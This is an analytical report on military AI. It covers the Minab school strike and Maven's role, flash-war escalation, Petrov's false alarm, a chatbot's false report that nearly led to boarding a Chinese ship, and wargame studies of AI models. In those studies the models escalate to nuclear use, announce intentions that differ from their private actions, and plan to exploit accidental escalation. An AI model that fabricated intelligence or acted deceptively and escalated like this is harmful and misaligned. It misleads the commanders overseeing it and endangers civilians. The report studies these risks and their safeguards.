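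Three sources told CNN that senior officers received a more general warning, in messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

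This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not. Both accounts may be true if the alerts flagged only the age of the data and not the playground that this particular building now had. An alert that applies to much of a target list is easy to dismiss, as the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings. Staff who expected Maven to catch such problems may also have shown automation bias.

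Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to the software or to their superiors. Anyone can check the satellite images, so the claim that the intelligence was out of date is much better supported than any claim about what commanders knew.

### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. In its main public statement on responsibility, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Yet an official quoted by the Associated Press (2026) said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school.

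Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

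The military had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen quotes a US official as saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. That may be a fair reason, but other sources said that Central Command had shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers while its forces were still bombing Iran. The people planning the next strikes therefore could not learn from the mistake.

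### What changed in the software

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which includes a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. The military added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the databases it draws on, so an error an analyst spots in Maven could remain in the original record.

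Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable, since the government maintains the databases. The changes to the software complicate the second claim. They suggest that software could have looked for this kind of error before the war if somebody had asked for it, although they don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

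Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven at the time. It worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If the supplier doesn't know how its model was used, it cannot correct a fault in the model or rule one out.

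### The software or the commanders

Critics who blame AI for these deaths have a serious argument about scale. Central Command probably could not have prepared so many targets so quickly without Maven, and Israeli officers would not have had 37,000 names to approve without Lavender. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, although Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets by itself. Both statements could be true if the recommendation only repeated an old database entry.

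*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds evidence from Somalia, where US forces tried out Maven in its early years. It reports that civilian harm rose after US forces began using AI, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced that harm. This counts against the promise that AI would make bombing more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump also loosened the rules for US strikes in Somalia in 2017.

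The rival explanation is that commanders chose a fast pace and a high tolerance for error, and software only made that choice easier to carry out. The same kind of mistake happens without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officials relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. Lewis said the civilian deaths he had studied often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies the way people already work.

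The evidence for the commanders' responsibility at Minab is strong. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of approval needed to use lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is about three months of full-time work for one person or a little over a week for ten.

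The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so they could have taken that week. The best argument for haste is surprise, because leaders and mobile missile launchers can hide once the first bomb falls. Since buildings can't move, commanders could have struck the urgent targets on the first day and checked the fixed ones before attacking them. They might have lost the chance to catch people or equipment inside the base, but that would have been a much smaller loss than hitting a school.

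If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, or commanders had heeded the warnings, the school would probably have survived. Without Maven, staff would still have worked from the same outdated entry, though a shorter target list might have omitted the building or left time to check a recent photograph. AI therefore probably contributed, mostly by making the pace possible, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the error. Lavender played a larger part in its errors because it picked out the wrong people itself, but officers still set the cutoff score, the length of the check and the number of civilians they were prepared to kill.

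An attacker has a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Human Rights Watch argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A commander cannot pass that duty to a program. But each party can easily blame another when the software company disclaims the data, the military says that humans decide, and the people who approved the strike relied on an entry somebody else wrote years ago. Publishing the investigation would make shifting blame harder.

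### Whether approval at this rate is control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Critics there feared that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision about Minab. He and the witnesses could both be right, since a person can make the final decision without being able to tell that it is wrong.

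An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds, without seeing the reasons for it, lacks control because he has the authority to refuse any target but no information about which ones to refuse. If one name in ten is wrong and he rejects only women, he will miss the men who were listed by mistake. It is less clear whether whoever approved the Minab strike had control, because nobody has published how long the review took or what the file contained. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at newer images.

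Checking a random sample can show how often a list is wrong, as the Israeli check apparently did, but it is a poor way to find a particular mistake. If a list of 1,000 targets includes one school and reviewers examine 200 targets at random, they have only a one in five chance of examining the school.

Control lay with the people who decided how long the target list would be, how quickly to attack and how many staff would check it. They could return some of that control to the reviewer by approving only as many targets a day as the staff can properly examine. They could also copy the brokers' hard limits and have the software reject any target whose intelligence nobody has checked against recent imagery. This would delay some legitimate attacks, and a commander in a hurry might order staff to switch the block off. But it would have delayed the missile strike on the school until somebody had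 looked at a recent image of it.

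## False alarms and the danger of a war that escalates too fast to stop

Maven let US commanders attack Iran faster, but they could still stop whenever they chose. Two armies with equally fast systems might be unable to stop if each side's machines reacted to the other's before anyone had time to intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, calls this a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010. It has never happened, so the concern is based on comparisons, near misses and simulations.

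### How a flash war would start

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre argues that because armies hide their software from their enemies, nobody can test how the two sides' systems will behave when they meet. Suppose armed drones from two countries patrol the same strait during a crisis. One misreads a manoeuvre and fires. The other side's drones fire back, the first side's drones treat this as an attack, and others nearby join in. By the time a commander understands what has happened, her forces have suffered losses, and she has little reason to believe the enemy did not intend them. Nobody can halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everybody.

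Such a spiral can happen without a malfunction. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives a harmless example from April 2011, when the Amazon price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million. One bookseller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the rival's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the first bookseller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a book that started at $100 would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds.

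Suppose that two armies' systems each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. After 20 replies, the attacks are 38 times as large as the first one. If each system answered with 20% less force, the fighting would die out. When the fighting does grow, the speed of the replies determines how far it grows before somebody can step in. People have 20 hours before the attacks are 38 times as large if the systems reply once an hour, but only 20 seconds if they reply once a second.

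### Where the comparison with markets fails

Scharre is right that war has no referee. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by a US Army officer and two academics, notes that combat lacks the central control of a financial exchange. The laws of war bind both sides, but they limit what an army may attack and have no rule for when it must pause. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but usually not within hours, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand.

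War also lacks a check on escalation that markets have. When a share's price falls far enough, somebody wants to buy it, whereas people who have just been attacked tend to want revenge. Because deaths can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel trades, armies have a stronger reason than trading firms to build in caution. An army at peace also usually loses little by delaying its weapons' response.

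Physical distance makes a flash war less likely. Trading programs can react to one another in thousandths of a second because only data has to move. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another, a warship needs days to cross an ocean, and a drone that has used up its weapons has to return for more. Two groups of drones could fight a battle over a strait in a minute, but a larger war would need new orders and supplies, which people would have time to refuse. People would still make that decision, though they might be too angry or frightened to refuse.

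Cyberattacks are closer to trading because they also travel as data. In Defense One's scenario, country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in kind. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds that allow each system to retaliate against more networks. The scenario requires both governments to let software counterattack by itself, which was not US policy, according to the essay.

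A flash war would require automatic retaliation on both sides. A Patriot battery in automatic mode shoots down a missile but does not attack the country that launched it, and no government has announced that it has given software the authority to retaliate with its main forces. For now, this is the best reason to doubt that a flash war is close, though competition between countries could change it.

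The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also describes how a false alarm could start a war even without automatic retaliation, when a person makes the decision. In this scenario, a warning system reports that Russian tanks are crossing the border between Poland and Lithuania, or that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes to decide and no way to verify the report, so she picks one of them.

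### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, from a bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

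Petrov doubted the alert. The United States had about a thousand land-based missiles and would not have started a nuclear war with five, because the Soviet Union could then have retaliated with almost everything it had. He was also an engineer who knew the warning system well and did not trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although real missiles would not have come within its view for several minutes.

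Defense One credits Petrov with not passing the alert to his superiors, although the rules required him to. Petrov later said that he did telephone them but reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and that he was far from certain he was right. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

People often cite Petrov as proof that a person should stay in the loop, and Defense One calls such a person a "human circuit breaker". But he had unusual advantages: several minutes, a second source of evidence and a good idea of how the system could fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had none of these. Petrov also thought that his colleagues, who had been trained purely as soldiers, might have reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended partly on who was on duty.

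Petrov's part in preventing a war is easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything himself. Senior officers and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. But if Petrov had reported that missiles were coming, they would have had only minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

People can also cause false alarms. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

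### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

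An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

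CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated, did not respond to its questions. Many outlets repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

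The cause of the chatbot's mistake is also uncertain. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its answer, but a misreading of an ambiguous manifest would fit the sources' description equally well.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though this may be an exaggeration. In 1993 US officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The incident also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. However, China had agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas an armed boarding during a war might have met resistance, and China's navy is much stronger now.

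Misplaced trust was a bigger danger than speed in this case. A cargo ship travels at about the speed of a cyclist, so the military could probably have spent several hours checking the report without losing track of the ship. The analyst trusted the chatbot, and commanders trusted the report because it looked like any other. Petrov knew he was dealing with a computer's judgement, but the people preparing to intercept the ship apparently did not. Speed may have contributed indirectly. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military that included turning intelligence into military capabilities faster. But there is no evidence that this analyst was in a hurry.

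The case only partly supports relying on people as a safeguard. The first person who could have caught the error passed it on, and others caught it only at the last moment. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. We cannot infer from one successful check how many false reports got through.

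A simple remedy would be to mark every finding that came from AI and link it to the original evidence. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable. With a label, commanders would have known which claim to check first. But if nearly every report carried a label, people would soon stop noticing it.

### AI models in simulated crises

The ship's commanders received one wrong fact from AI, but researchers have also studied models that choose a country's next move. In studies from 2024, language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and in one case they were more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now obsolete, and most such studies asked for only a single decision or used very simple games.

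In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let crises develop over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

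Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating up to three steps further than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Eight of the options involved a concession, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

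GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and never beat another model in them, but when games had a deadline it used nuclear weapons in all of them and won 75%. This suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. The result is weaker evidence about speed, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the model's time to think. Payne also acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have influenced the result.

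The main objection is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. Deaths did not count toward victory or defeat. Some players' instructions also included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude quoted it when explaining why it had threatened a nuclear strike. People might have used nuclear weapons under these rules too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

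Payne argues that the set-up did not determine the models' behaviour, because they responded to it very differently. For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is a fair reply, but the rules could still have made every model more aggressive. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The press was less cautious. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI.

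A larger study published in August had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

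The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues measured the share of answers that chose nuclear use, while Payne measured the share of games that included it. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, so if each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rules of Payne's games and the presence of an opponent who fought back probably explain much of the remaining difference, since Jensen and colleagues asked one question at a time and did not reward any answer.

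Their results are still worrying for anyone who might ask a model for advice. They asked each model every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite advice if asked again. This study also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

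### Promises and hotlines

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The US and Chinese statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check compliance. It is still useful because two rivals have publicly agreed on a limit that each can hold the other to. But it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind that decision. In 1983 people also decided whether to launch Soviet missiles, and a computer's false alarm was dangerous because it might have misled them. The statement would not have prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship either, since that operation did not involve using nuclear weapons.

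A hotline lets one government tell another that an attack was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after struggling to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

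A call to explain that an escalation was accidental will help only if the person who answers believes it. In Payne's games, models that had escalated by accident sometimes produced plans to exploit the fear this caused, and a real government might suspect its enemy of doing the same. A call would also be too slow to stop a battle that lasted a minute, though it might prevent another.

Governments can also agree in advance how their machines should behave. In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement that set rules for warships and aircraft meeting at sea. Such rules would be most useful before anyone fired, while both sides still wanted to avoid a fight.

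### A circuit breaker for war

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the stock market's circuit breaker. Treaties would require every country to build one into its autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. A measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, would trigger it. All sides' systems would then pause or reduce their attacks, but their sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening.

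The proposed measure would suit a war that grew over days, because new fronts do not open in seconds. To stop a flash war, the circuit breaker would have to count events that happen faster, such as shots or cyberattacks. The essay concedes that an aggressor could benefit by staying below the limit, and suggests allowing defenders to respond in proportion. An aggressor might also rush to seize as much as possible before the pause, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell shares in January 2016.

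Checking compliance would be even harder, because an army could remove the circuit breaker from its software the day after an inspection. The essay's precedent is the successful international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, but that body's inspectors can test chemicals and count containers.

Each side would therefore have to trust the other to pause. Defense One describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off fighting on, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. If country B halts its counterattacks and country A does not, B becomes very vulnerable.

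An army can avoid part of this problem by delaying retaliation without lowering its defences. It could let machines shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on the country that launched them. It could do this without the enemy's agreement, and would have good reason to, since it would also suffer if a false alarm started a war.

It could also limit the size of its automatic replies. If one side answers each attack with 20% more force and the other with 20% less, every pair of replies makes the attacks 4% smaller, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. One side can therefore stop the spiral alone, but it has to accept more damage than it inflicts. An enemy that had attacked on purpose could exploit this. The approach is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because disabling the attacker's computers may be the quickest way to defend one's own.
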